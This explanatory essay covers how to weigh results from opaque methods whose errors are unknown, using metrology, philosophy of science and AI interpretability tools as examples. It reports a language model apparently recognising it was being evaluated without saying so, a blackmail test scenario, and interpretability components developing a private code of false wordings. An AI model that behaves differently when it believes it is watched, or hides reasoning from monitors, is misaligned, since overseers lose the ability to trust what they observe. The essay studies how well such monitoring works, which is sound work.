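# How much weight to give results from opaque measurement methods whose errors are not yet understood

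## What an opaque method is and what an error model does

A measurement method is opaque when its users cannot trace how its input becomes its output. New instruments are often opaque, and they often produce results before anyone knows how, or how often, they go wrong. Microscopists have faced this situation, and more recently so have researchers who study the insides of neural networks. It raises the question of how much a result should change anyone's mind when nobody knows how easily the method could have produced it by mistake.

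A recent example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, described in May 2026. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, writes an English passage about an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that passage, and the two are trained together to make the match close. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from using the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it worked on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. On 26% of the problems, the passages indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in. The model's own written answers to the programming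 problems seldom or never mentioned a test.

Nobody can check the 26% directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this and reports three indirect checks. The researchers compared test transcripts with real use, pushed the model's internal state towards or away from a representation of testing, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The readings moved in the expected direction each time, though several of the differences from the rewriting were within the noise. The instrument also flagged two of 50 control transcripts of everyday programming (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But the researchers do not claim that a reading of 20% means the model holds the belief 20% of the time. On one test,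 which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the instrument found less awareness than the model had openly written down.

Is the 26% evidence that the model took the problems for a test? If so, how much should it raise a doubter's confidence in that claim? Is it enough to justify believing the claim, or only to justify looking further? The same questions arise for any instrument whose errors are not yet understood, and most of the vocabulary for answering them comes from metrology, the science of measurement.

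### Errors, and models of them

The measurand is the quantity or feature that a method is meant to measure. The official definition refers to the quantity "intended to be measured", and *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* concludes that an analyst must think clearly beforehand about what that is. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* gives the example of a metal bar, whose length is not definite at high precision until someone specifies a temperature. "Evaluation awareness" is much vaguer than the length of a bar. One passage counted as a sign of it called the text "consistent with swebench task format", and recognising a format may or may not amount to believing that one is under test.

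An artifact is a result that comes from the method or its surroundings rather than from the quantity being measured. One of the autoencoder's passages contained the false claim that the model's input included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone who has the input can catch that artifact. An invented claim about the model's reasoning would look the same, but readers would have no input to check it against.

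Metrologists traditionally divide error into random error, which varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error.

An error model is an account of how a method goes wrong, with how often or by how much. To see what it adds, suppose that a cook tips out a packet of flour sold as 250 g, and the kitchen scale shows 250 g. On the bare reading the packet is honest. Now the cook puts brass weights of 100, 200 and 500 g on the scale, and each reads 6 g too high. Repeated weighings of the flour scatter with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their average) of 2 g. The worktop is not quite level, which adds an uncertainty of about 2 g, and the brass weights leave the 6 g correction itself uncertain by 1 g. The correction brings the reading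 down to 244 g. The remaining contributions, if they are independent, combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 g

The result is now 244 g, give or take 3 g, which is two standard deviations below the weight on the label, so the packet is probably short. If the cook had only weighed the flour a hundred times and averaged the readings, the scatter would have shrunk from 2 g to 0.2 g, but the average would have stayed at about 250 g.

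This error model is also validated, because the cook checked it against known weights. (Running a method on inputs of known value, to correct it or to learn its errors, is called calibration.) The brass weights only went up to 500 g, so the check doesn't show how the scale behaves at 3 kg. A leaflet in the box that says the scale is accurate "to 1 g" also states an error model, but that model isn't validated until somebody tries the scale on known weights.

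Errors also come from outside the instrument. Bokulich and Parker give an error budget, an itemised list of sources of uncertainty, for measuring a piece of string with a metal tape. The tape's manufacture and calibration contribute 0.2 mm. The string contributes 3.0 mm by not lying straight, 2.0 mm by stretching and shrinking, and 2.0 mm through its frayed ends. The total is 4.2 mm, so an error model of the tape alone would leave out nearly all of the uncertainty.

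For a method that gives a yes-or-no result, the error model can consist of just two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the feature that test positive, and the false positive rate is the share of cases without the feature that test positive.

### Why a method may be opaque

Sometimes nobody knows the physical principle behind a method, or the accepted account of it is wrong. Microscopists trusted their images before the physicist Ernst Abbe pointed out how much diffraction, the spreading of light around small structures, matters to how a microscope works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), following the philosopher Ian Hacking, notes that they continued to trust the images after the theory changed. One reason Hacking gave was that experimenters intervened on what they were looking at. They stained a cell or injected fluid into it and saw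 the image change as it should, and this check did not require a correct theory of the lens.

In other cases the principle is clear, but there are too many steps to follow. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) gives the exact formula for inserting an activation into the oracle, which is to rescale it to the length of the oracle's own internal vector at that position and add the two. Anyone with the published weights can repeat the arithmetic that follows, but it involves billions of operations, and no one can follow them through to the answer. Publishing more about the tool would not make it less opaque, and the paper itself likens it to a "black-box question-answering system".

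A method can also be opaque because someone who knows how it works, or could find out, will not tell. For example, the maker of a laboratory analyser may keep its software secret. This kind of opacity affects only people without access to the information, and disclosure removes it. A method can be both secret and complex. Anthropic released trained autoencoders for several open models, but outsiders do not have the weights of the one used to read Claude Opus 4.6. Even with those weights, they would still have to make sense of the billions of steps.

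An opaque method can still have an error model, whatever makes it opaque. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested activation oracles on models trained to hint at one secret word without ever writing it. They knew which of twenty possible words each model held, so they could mark every answer right or wrong without understanding how the oracle reached it. Across four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method of estimating confidence, the share of right answers ranged from 17% to 65%.

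The counting showed that one oracle's stated confidence was on average higher when its answer was wrong. Asked how confident it was, it gave 100% for a correct answer and 100% for an incorrect one. A device's report of its own reliability is another output, with errors of its own. The measured rates also apply to a particular set-up. When the same oracle was given activations from a different layer of the network, its accuracy fell from 41% to 6%.

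A transparent method can also have errors that nobody has measured. In 2011, the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos travelling from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. They seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team understood its apparatus and published an error budget with 6.9 nanoseconds of random uncertainty and 7.4 of systematic uncertainty. These combine to about 10 nanoseconds, which puts the result six standard deviations from the speed of light. As Bokulich and Parker recount, an optical fibre cable was not screwed in all the way and a clock had drifted. Neither fault was in the error budget, and nobody had measured the cable's effect on the result.

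### Getting the same answer again

A method is repeatable if it gives the same answer when applied again to the same thing under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the official metrology vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), has separate entries for repeatability and validation. A method can be repeatable without being valid. For example, a thermometer hanging in the sun will give much the same reading all through a still afternoon, but the reading will be too high because the sun heats the thermometer above the air temperature.

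The autoencoder's reconstruction score measures how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's passage, so it only checks one half of the instrument against the other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the score depends on the passage's specific claims, using a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed each of 1,517 specific claims in turn to a false alternative and looked for a drop in the score. Only about 2% of the changes produced a clear drop. That figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related control, a topic known to be present was detected only 28% of the time. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the score would depend mainly on the general drift of the passage, and most of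 the specific claims could be false without affecting it.

In a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known, Dingeto found that in all five runs of ordinary training the two halves developed a private code of false wordings that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, trained apart from the pair, relied on those wordings far less. The share of such claims that mattered to the reconstruction was between 0.53 and 0.89 for the original reconstructor and between 0.08 and 0.23 for the second. There is no sign that such a code has developed to any great extent in Anthropic's own instrument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased its passages, shuffled them and translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

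A passage free of private codes can still contain false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one released autoencoder's reconstructor as a judge. It ranked the passage written for an activation above passages written for other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent passage that differed from the original in a single false claim, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time. With 35 such pairs and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is barely distinguishable from chance. The experiment also treats the verbalizer's own passage as true, which it may not be, so it shows more about how weakly the judge responds to a changed detail than about whether the details are true.

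Repetition can be informative when the repeated answers have been compared with a known truth, as they were in two studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur in the passages for neighbouring words are more often true, and Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement among twenty answers from an oracle is a usable measure of confidence. Without that comparison, repetition shows only that the method is consistent.

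### From error rates to belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, turns an error model into a change of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% makes odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

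The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a "yes" from a yes-or-no method, it equals the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If the sensitivity is 60% and the false positive rate is 20%, the ratio for a "yes" is 3. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 cases, 10 have the feature and the method flags 6 of them; 90 lack it and the method flags 18. So 6 of the 24 flagged cases have the feature. If the ratio were 1, even a striking result would leave the odds unchanged.

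Putting the autoencoder's figures into the formula, 26% divided by something under 1%, gives a ratio above 26. That ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates that a transcript comes from SWE-bench and not from ordinary use, which no one doubted. The ratio for the claim that the model took the problem for a test requires the rate of flags among transcripts where it did and the rate among transcripts where it did not, and nobody can sort the transcripts that way. The verbalizer, itself a copy of Claude, may infer the word "benchmark" from the look of a programming problem. In that case flags would be about as common whether the model suspected a test or not, and the ratio would be close to 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a single activation gives the verbalizer little to draw such inferences from. Their steering experiment is better evidence on this point, since the readings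 rose and fell while the tasks stayed the same. It supports a ratio above 1 but doesn't establish how far above.

Without an error model, the likelihood ratio is unknown, or at best known only to be above or below 1. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result is evidence before someone has validated the method. When an instrument's reliability is uncertain, updating on its result requires a more careful calculation than multiplying the prior odds by a single likelihood ratio.

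How a result will be used also matters. Bokulich and Parker argue that one should judge an estimate of uncertainty by whether it is adequate for a given purpose, and some purposes demand much more than others. Nobody should believe a claim that has only a 25% chance of being true, but it may well be worth an afternoon of checking. Anthropic's researchers mostly used their autoencoder this way, to find leads to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's passages suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it, so their conclusion rested on data that anyone with access could read and no longer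 depended on the autoencoder's error rate.

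## Whether a result can be evidence before its errors are understood

Everyone in this debate agrees that a result counts for more once somebody understands how the method goes wrong, but they disagree about how much it counts before then. Strict philosophers hold that nobody may yet claim the result as evidence. Permissive ones reply that scientists have often had good evidence from instruments they did not understand. Reliabilists think the result's weight depends on whether the method is in fact reliable.

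### Tests that could have gone the other way

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a good fit between data and a claim is too easy to get to count as evidence by itself. In *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence* (2000), she therefore also requires that the procedure that produced the data would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. She calls a test that meets both conditions severe, and holds that data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test.

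One of Mayo's examples is Heinrich Hertz's test of whether cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated glass tube between two electrodes, carry electric charge. The needle of his electrometer did not move, so he concluded that they carry none. Fourteen years later J. J. Thomson objected that Hertz had left too much gas in the tube, which would have kept the needle still even if the rays carried charge. When Thomson pumped out more of the gas, the deflection appeared. Hertz's observation fitted his claim, but because his test could hardly have contradicted it, on Mayo's account the motionless needle was never evidence that the rays were neutral, even before anyone had spotted the problem.

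The same reasoning applies to positive results. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber announced that his detector, a large metal bar, had picked up gravitational waves. His critics suspected that he had decided what to count as a signal only after searching the data. If noise has a 5% chance of producing each of 20 unrelated patterns, an analyst who looks for all 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one in noise alone. If the critics were right, Weber would probably have found something that fitted his claim even if his data were only noise.

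Metrologists have a strict rule that a measurement result is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. A cook who reads 250 g on one scale and 243 g on another cannot tell whether the scales disagree without knowing how far off each may be. But this rule is about reporting, and an incomplete result may still be useful. A result that follows the rule can also be wrong, because the stated uncertainty may leave out an error, as the OPERA team's left out the loose cable.

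Severity is a stronger demand, and it is hard to apply to new instruments. Mayo's second condition concerns the probability of getting the result if the claim is false, and nobody knows that probability for a method whose errors nobody has studied. Weber's critics had reasons to think that his procedure easily gave false positives, but the first users of a new instrument may have no reason to think either way. If unknown severity counts as no severity, then the first results from every instrument were not evidence until someone measured its error rate.

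Mayo does not go that far. She allows that people may know a good deal about how a type of data can mislead and still be unsure whether they have any evidence for a claim. She also thinks that some of the strongest severity arguments use no numbers. Her favourite comes from Hacking and concerns dense bodies, small dark spots that electron microscopes show in blood platelets. Instruments that work on different physical principles show the same spots, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all produced the same artifact. The argument needs no formal model of any of the instruments, but it does need some reason to think that they would not all go wrong in the same way.

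### Using an instrument with the wrong theory

In *Data and Phenomena* (1989), James Woodward defends a more permissive position. He distinguishes data, the marks an instrument records, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that the marks are evidence for. He argues that explaining in detail what caused the data is neither necessary nor sufficient for treating them as reliable.

Being able to explain how an instrument works is not sufficient to make its results good evidence. Someone may know exactly why a faulty balance reads too high, but the reading is still wrong. A good instrument can also be useless for a particular job. When physicists at CERN were looking for the W and Z particles in 1983, they used electronic detectors instead of a bubble chamber. They understood well how the particles would leave traces in a bubble chamber, but it records everything that passes through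 it, and the particles are so rare that finding one would have meant picking out a single photograph among many millions.

Woodward uses the early history of the bubble chamber to show that an explanation is not necessary. The chamber is a tank of superheated liquid, which is hotter than its boiling point but has not yet boiled. A charged particle crossing the tank leaves a trail of bubbles, which a camera photographs. Donald Glaser invented the device in 1952–53, and physicists used it to detect particles from the mid-1950s onwards. The bubbles form because the particle deposits heat, which makes the liquid boil along its path, but Glaser and the others who first worked on the chamber believed that repulsion between like electric charges formed them. A detailed and correct theory of the process came only in 1958. For several years, physicists drew conclusions about particles from photographs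 while holding a false theory of how the photographs were produced. Woodward takes it as obvious that they could be justified in doing so.

He is surely right about this case. Ignorance was harmless here because reading a particle's path from a photograph requires only that a charged particle leaves bubbles where it has been, which both theories implied. If a physicist had instead used the repulsion theory to work out a particle's charge from the size of its bubbles, the conclusion would have depended on the part of the theory that was false.

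*Microscopes*, a chapter of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, makes a similar point. Users went on trusting the microscope after Abbe's theory of 1873 changed the accepted account of how it works, although a president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded from the theory that seeing through a microscope could not be compared with ordinary sight. Hacking argues that people need theory to make a microscope, but not to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, but they learn by practice which features of an image to ignore, such as the lopsided fringes that one type of microscope puts around objects.

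Hacking reports that in 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of living tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory because he thought that people who look at something obscure each see it in their own way. He also reports that as late as the 1860s there were serious debates about whether the globules microscopists saw, which were artifacts, were part of living material. Practice does teach people to recognise artifacts, but it may take a long time, and meanwhile they may believe in things that are not there.

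A more general problem with arguing from these cases is that we remember the bubble chamber and the microscope because they worked. Weber also did not know everything that could shake his bar, and the French physicist René Blondlot claimed to detect a new kind of radiation, the N-ray, which nobody believes in now. Successful instruments show that a method can be reliable while its users misunderstand it, but not how often that happens, which is what the user of a new method wants to know.

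### Finding errors without explaining them

Much of Woodward's paper describes how investigators check an instrument's reliability without a theory of how it works. In the 1920s, physicists in Vienna claimed that carbon atoms broke up and emitted protons when alpha particles (helium nuclei) struck them. Ernest Rutherford and James Chadwick in Cambridge disagreed. Both laboratories relied on people who watched a screen through a microscope and counted the tiny flashes that particles made on it. The detector was in effect the human eye, and nobody had a full theory of vision. The Cambridge group tested its observers on sources with known properties and found that counts below 10 or above 80 a minute tended to be inaccurate. It also concluded that observers probably could not tell protons from alpha particles by the brightness of the flash, which the Vienna method required them to do. When Chadwick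 visited Vienna, he removed the source of particles without telling the counters, and they went on reporting flashes.

In other cases, investigators cannot measure an error but can show that it is too small to matter. In the early 1970s, a group at CERN was looking for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction in which a neutrino strikes an atomic nucleus and comes out again as a neutrino. Neutrinos leave no track in a bubble chamber, so the group looked for showers of other particles without the long, straight track of a muon. They took about 290,000 photographs and found roughly 100 candidates. Neutrons knocked out of the surrounding equipment could produce the same picture, and no available theory could predict how many there would be. However, the physicists only needed to show that neutrons could not account for all the candidates. Several rough estimates, made on different assumptions,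 agreed on an upper limit low enough to show this. Many of the group found this convincing, though some wanted to understand the neutrons better first.

The holdouts had a point, as a rival experiment in the United States soon showed. That group had first concluded that it was also seeing neutral currents. To catch more of the muons that might be escaping its apparatus, it then moved the rear detector forward and replaced four feet of iron shielding with 13 inches of steel. The neutral currents seemed to disappear, and many members of the group decided that they did not exist. But other particles were now getting through the thinner shield, and the detector registered them as muons. The group found the mistake only after a more careful analysis. Understanding the mechanism is most useful when someone changes a method or applies it to new cases, and the old checks may no longer hold.

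Woodward accepts that knowledge of the mechanism is one relevant consideration among many, and that a large enough mistake about the mechanism can undermine a claim to reliability. He claims only that data can still count as evidence without that knowledge.

Woodward's later work is closer to Mayo's than the labels "strict" and "permissive" suggest. *Data, Phenomena, and Reliability* (Woodward 2000) argues that evidence depends on a pattern of counterfactual dependence between the data and investigators' conclusions about the phenomena. Roughly, if the phenomenon had been absent or different, the investigators would have reached a different conclusion. Hertz's experiment fails this test, because he would have reached the same conclusion whether or not the rays carried charge.

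The reasons for expecting such dependence may be general, such as a type of method's record of telling protons from alpha particles, or local to one use of the method. When the physicist Samuel Ting found signs of a new particle, he changed the thickness of his target by a factor of two. The count should change by the same factor if the particles came from the target, but not if they were scattering off the side of a magnet. He also changed the magnet's current by 10%, which should not move a real peak. Tests like these can support a single result even from an apparatus with no track record, but they rule out only the faults that somebody has thought to test for.

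### Reliable in fact, or known to be reliable

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, discuss computer methods that are opaque because they have too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that good software engineering, which some critics hope will solve the problem, creates opacity of its own because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part of a system from people working on another. If justification required someone to check every step, most results in computational science would be unjustified.

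Durán and Formanek apply process reliabilism, an older theory of knowledge, to computer simulations. The theory holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot retrace the process. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone knew how eyesight works. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability for a simulation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to algorithms generally and defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, not merely a track record. A new instrument may therefore be reliable before anyone has used it, and a short run of successes may only be luck.

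Critics object that a method's reliability doesn't help users who have no reason to believe it is reliable. Two laboratories might each receive a sealed analyser that neither tests. One machine is excellent and the other is faulty, but they look the same and print the same kind of report. If reliability alone justifies belief, the laboratory with the excellent machine is justified in believing its results and the other isn't, although neither can cite any evidence the other lacks. That may be an acceptable judgement from outside, but it doesn't help the people in the laboratories, who want to know which kind of machine they have.

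Durán answers that users can look for reliability indicators. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the three kinds in his 2023 version: how well people have designed, built and maintained the algorithm; its basis in established science and expert assessment; and the social processes through which communities come to accept it and its outputs.

This is a sensible answer, but it brings the view much closer to its critics' position, because trust in a result now rests on the indicators rather than on reliability alone. The indicators also differ greatly in value. Comparing outputs with known truths tests reliability directly, while acceptance by a community is evidence of reliability only if the community would have noticed a bad method. In Vienna, for example, the whole laboratory had confidence in the counters despite their errors.

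"Reliable" is also a poor guide to evidence when it means "right most of the time". If one case in a hundred has a feature, a device that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time, but its answers are no evidence of whether the feature is present. A method can also be wrong most of the time and still be informative. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, the weakest activation oracle named the secret word only 17% of the time, but random guessing among the twenty possible words would be right only 5% of the time. Such a method has no single accuracy figure either, since an oracle's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer of the network it reads.

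The philosopher Kent Staley takes account of both the method and what its users know. Whether data are evidence for a claim may depend on facts about the method, as Mayo thinks, but investigators also have to defend the statement that they have such evidence. Staley calls that statement secure to the extent that it stays true across the situations that, for all they know, might be real. OPERA's claim to have strong evidence that neutrinos had arrived early was true only if the timing system had no large hidden fault. For all the team knew at first, it might have had one, so the claim was insecure even though the calculations behind it were correct.

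Investigators can make such a statement more secure by learning more, for example by inspecting the cables, or by claiming less. Suppose a cook has never tested the kitchen scale but has good reason to think that no such scale is off by more than 20 g. If it reads 250 g, the cook can't conclude that the packet holds 250 g, but can safely say that it holds at least 230 g. The physicists at CERN did much the same when they settled for an upper limit on the neutrons. Neither approach removes the difficulty entirely, because people can't check a claim against faults they haven't thought of.

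### Some weight, known weight and enough to accept

Much of this dispute arises because people use "evidence" to mean different things. A result has some weight in favor of a claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1, and a known weight if someone can say how far above, at least within limits. The result is enough to accept the claim if, together with what else is known, it makes the claim safe to rely on for the purpose at hand.

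Whether a result is evidence, how precisely its weight is known, and whether it is enough to accept a claim are separate questions. Suppose a new detector catches 60% of the cases that have some feature, and its false positive rate is somewhere between 5% and 50%. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is then between 1.2 and 12. If a case had a 10% chance of having the feature before the test, a "yes" raises that to somewhere between 12% and 57%. The result is evidence, but its users know its weight only very roughly. Now suppose tests on known samples fix the false positive rate at 5%. The weight of a "yes" is now known and large, but there is still a 43% chance that the case lacks the feature, and most people would want more evidence before accepting the claim.

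Several of the positions are compatible once we keep these apart. Woodward's examples show that a result can have weight, and that people can learn roughly how much, before anyone understands the mechanism. The metrologists' rule requires that the weight be known. Mayo's severity requirement is mainly about when someone may infer a claim. In a later blog post, *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment*, she says that investigators should probe the ways an answer could be wrong, and fairly well rule them out, before they claim "decent evidence" for it. Durán and Formanek write about justified belief, which is also a matter of acceptance. A physicist in 1956 could have agreed with all of them. The photographs had weight, tests with known particles could show how much, and accepting a surprising new particle required more than one photograph.

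One remaining disagreement is about whether evidence depends on what people know at the time. Mayo says that Hertz never had evidence that cathode rays are neutral. Others would say that his results were evidence, given what he knew, but stopped being evidence after Thomson's discovery. On Mayo's account, a new method's results may or may not already be evidence, and nobody can yet tell which. On the other account, whether they are evidence depends on what the method's users know now, and later discoveries can change the answer without showing that anyone was wrong to give the earlier one.

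People also disagree about what to do when they know almost nothing about a method's errors, as with the sealed analyser. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to the ways the analyser might behave and calculate how much its report should change our beliefs. Mayo rejects this whole approach because she thinks scientists seldom have the information it requires, such as a complete list of rival hypotheses. She also objects that a Bayesian calculation uses only the data actually observed, and so leaves out how hard someone like Weber had to search for them. The long argument about the foundations of statistics includes whether Bayesians can account for the search without giving up their own principles.

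Some questions of reliability would remain even with better error rates. Peschard (2012), in *Forging Model/World relations*, imagines two ways of measuring violent crime. One counts only outdoor assaults and shows no increase. The other also counts domestic violence and shows an increase. The outdoor count may be accurate, but it is a reliable test of the claim "violent crime has not increased" only if domestic violence does not belong in the total. People have to decide whether it does, because checking the count cannot settle that.

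## How far a report of unknown reliability should move belief

People who don't know a method's error rates can still use its results in a calculation by assigning a probability to each possible rate. For the earlier detector with a sensitivity of 60%, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 12 if the false positive rate is 5% and 1.2 if it is 50%. If the two rates are equally likely, the probability of a yes when the feature is absent is their average, 27.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60 divided by 27.5, or about 2.2. This is close to the pessimistic 1.2 because most false positives come from the worse kind of detector. Averaging the two likelihood ratios would give 6.6, which is too high because Bayes' rule requires averaging the false positive rates before dividing.

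A yes also makes the higher false positive rate more likely, because a detector with more false positives gives a yes more often. A yes on the next case should therefore count for less. The calculation has to update the probabilities of the claim and of each false positive rate together.

### A model of an instrument that may be worthless

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, models a report of unknown reliability with four yes-or-no questions: whether the hypothesis is true, whether a testable consequence of it holds, whether the instrument is reliable, and whether its report is positive. Suppose archaeologists want to know whether traders reached an island before the year 900, and they use a new technique of unknown reliability to date a pot found there. The hypothesis is that traders arrived before 900. The testable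 consequence is that the pot is from before 900, which is more likely if the hypothesis is true. The report is positive if the technique dates the pot to before 900.

Bovens and Hartmann treat an instrument as either perfect or worthless. With probability r it is reliable and always gives the right answer. Otherwise it gives a yes with probability a, whatever the truth is. Real instruments are rarely so extreme, but this simplification lets r and a describe everything users do not know about their instrument.

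If the pot is old, a yes can come about in two ways. The technique may be reliable, which has probability r, or it may be faulty and give a yes by luck, which has probability (1 − r)a. If the pot is not old, only luck can produce a yes. The likelihood ratio for the pot being old is therefore:

[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

When r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. If r drops to 0.1 and a stays at 0.5, the ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.45, or about 1.2. The ratio is above 1 whenever r is above zero, so on these assumptions a yes from an almost certainly worthless instrument is still evidence, though very weak. How high to set r is a factual question, and the accuracy of scientists' past error estimates is relevant to it.

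The hypothesis about the traders gains less support than the claim about the pot, because an old pot might have arrived later and early traders might have left only new ones. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, the hypothesis starts at a probability of 1/2, r and a are both 1/2, and the consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. The probability of a yes is then 3/4 × 0.75 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.625 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 × 0.75 + 3/4 × 0.25 = 0.375 if it is false. That 5 to 3 ratio raises the hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 5/8. A technique known to be perfect would raise it to 3/4, so doubt about the instrument halves the gain.

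### When the result is surprising

Now suppose the pot has only a 1% probability of being old before the test. With r and a at 0.5, the likelihood ratio is still 3, so a yes raises that probability to about 2.9%. The same yes has a much larger effect on the probability that the technique is reliable, which falls from 50% to about 2%. Of 2,000 such tests, 1,000 use a reliable technique and give 10 yeses, all correct. The other 1,000 use a faulty technique and give 500 yeses, 5 of them correct by chance. Only 10 of the 510 yeses therefore come from a reliable technique.

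In general, a yes multiplies the odds that the instrument is reliable by c/a, where c is the probability, judged before the test, that the consequence holds, and a is the probability that a faulty instrument gives a yes. Trust in the instrument therefore falls whenever c is less than a. Unfortunately, an excellent new instrument that reveals something unexpected loses as much trust as a faulty one that gives the same report, because its users cannot tell from the report which they have.

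On Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, a technique can regain lost trust by repeatedly giving the same answer. A faulty technique has only a 50% chance of giving each further yes about the pot, so each one doubles the odds that the technique is reliable. Trust climbs from 2% to 4%, then to 7%, and after seven yeses it reaches 56%, higher than where it started. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model against how people revise their trust in sources and found support for it. Whether people should regain trust this way depends on how faulty instruments actually behave.

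### Asking again or asking another instrument

Many scientists would rather have one positive result from each of two instruments than two from the same instrument. Philosophers call the general idea that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann found that the thesis sometimes fails in their model.

The table gives the probability of two yeses about the same consequence. Where there are two instruments, they have the same r and a, and each is faulty independently of the other.

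| | Two yeses if the pot is old | Two yeses if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = a = 0.5, one instrument | 62.5% | 12.5% | 5 |
| r = a = 0.5, two instruments | 56.3% | 6.3% | 9 |
| r = a = 0.1, one instrument | 10.9% | 0.9% | about 12 |
| r = a = 0.1, two instruments | 3.6% | 0.8% | about 4.5 |

If a faulty instrument gives a yes with probability 0.5, using two instruments instead of one halves the chance of a false double yes and hardly affects the chance of a true one. If that probability is 0.1, a false double yes is already rare with one instrument, so a second adds little protection but makes a true double yes much less likely. A single instrument gives both yeses if it is reliable, whereas with two, at least one is probably faulty and will usually give a no.

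The same effect appears in how much users trust the instruments. If the pot was initially as likely to be old as not, two yeses from a single instrument with r and a at 0.1 raise the probability that it is reliable from 10% to 85%, while one yes from each of two such instruments raises it to only 43% for each. Two instruments give stronger support than one when (1 − r)(1 − a) is less than one half, which always holds if each instrument is more likely than not to be reliable.

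This comparison applies after two positive reports, so a laboratory cannot use it alone to decide which instruments to buy. Bovens and Hartmann point out that a researcher choosing a strategy does not yet know whether the reports will be positive. The choice should also depend on how often each strategy would produce a negative report and how serious the different mistakes would be.

### When further support lowers confidence

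A second old pot can weaken the case for early traders. Suppose the archaeologists use the same technique to date two different pots, and both come out as old. The hypothesis that traders came early starts at 50%, and each pot has a 30% chance of being old if it is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Suppose also that r, the chance that the technique is reliable, and a, the chance that an unreliable technique calls a pot old, are both 0.5. The first result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 61%, but the second lowers it to 58%. Old pots are uncommon even if traders came early, so two old results in a row are more likely to come from a technique that calls half of all pots old than from a reliable one. Trust in the technique falls from 50% to 24% after the first result and to 15% after the second.

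Bovens and Hartmann give the exact condition. With p for the probability of each consequence if the hypothesis is true and q for its probability if the hypothesis is false, the second yes lowers confidence when

a(1 − r)(p + q − a) + pqr < 0

This can happen only if a is larger than p + q, meaning that a faulty instrument is more likely to give a yes than an accurate one would be. In their model, a second yes about the first pot never lowers confidence.

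Theoretical support for the instrument can also make a yes weaker evidence. If an expert offers a theory that makes the technique more likely to be reliable, and the theory has nothing to do with the hypothesis, a yes always becomes stronger evidence. But suppose the technique works only on clay from the mainland, which is more likely to be on the island if traders came early. For simplicity, suppose too that the pot is old exactly when the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis starts at 50%, a is 0.4, and the archaeologists at first give the technique a 55% chance of being reliable. The expert convinces them that the chance is 80% if traders came early and 40% if they did not. Their overall trust in the technique rises to 60%, yet a yes now leaves them slightly less confident in the hypothesis than it would have before, at 79% instead of 80%. This is because they now think the technique is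 more likely to be unreliable if the hypothesis is false, which raises the chance of a yes in that case from 18% to 24%.

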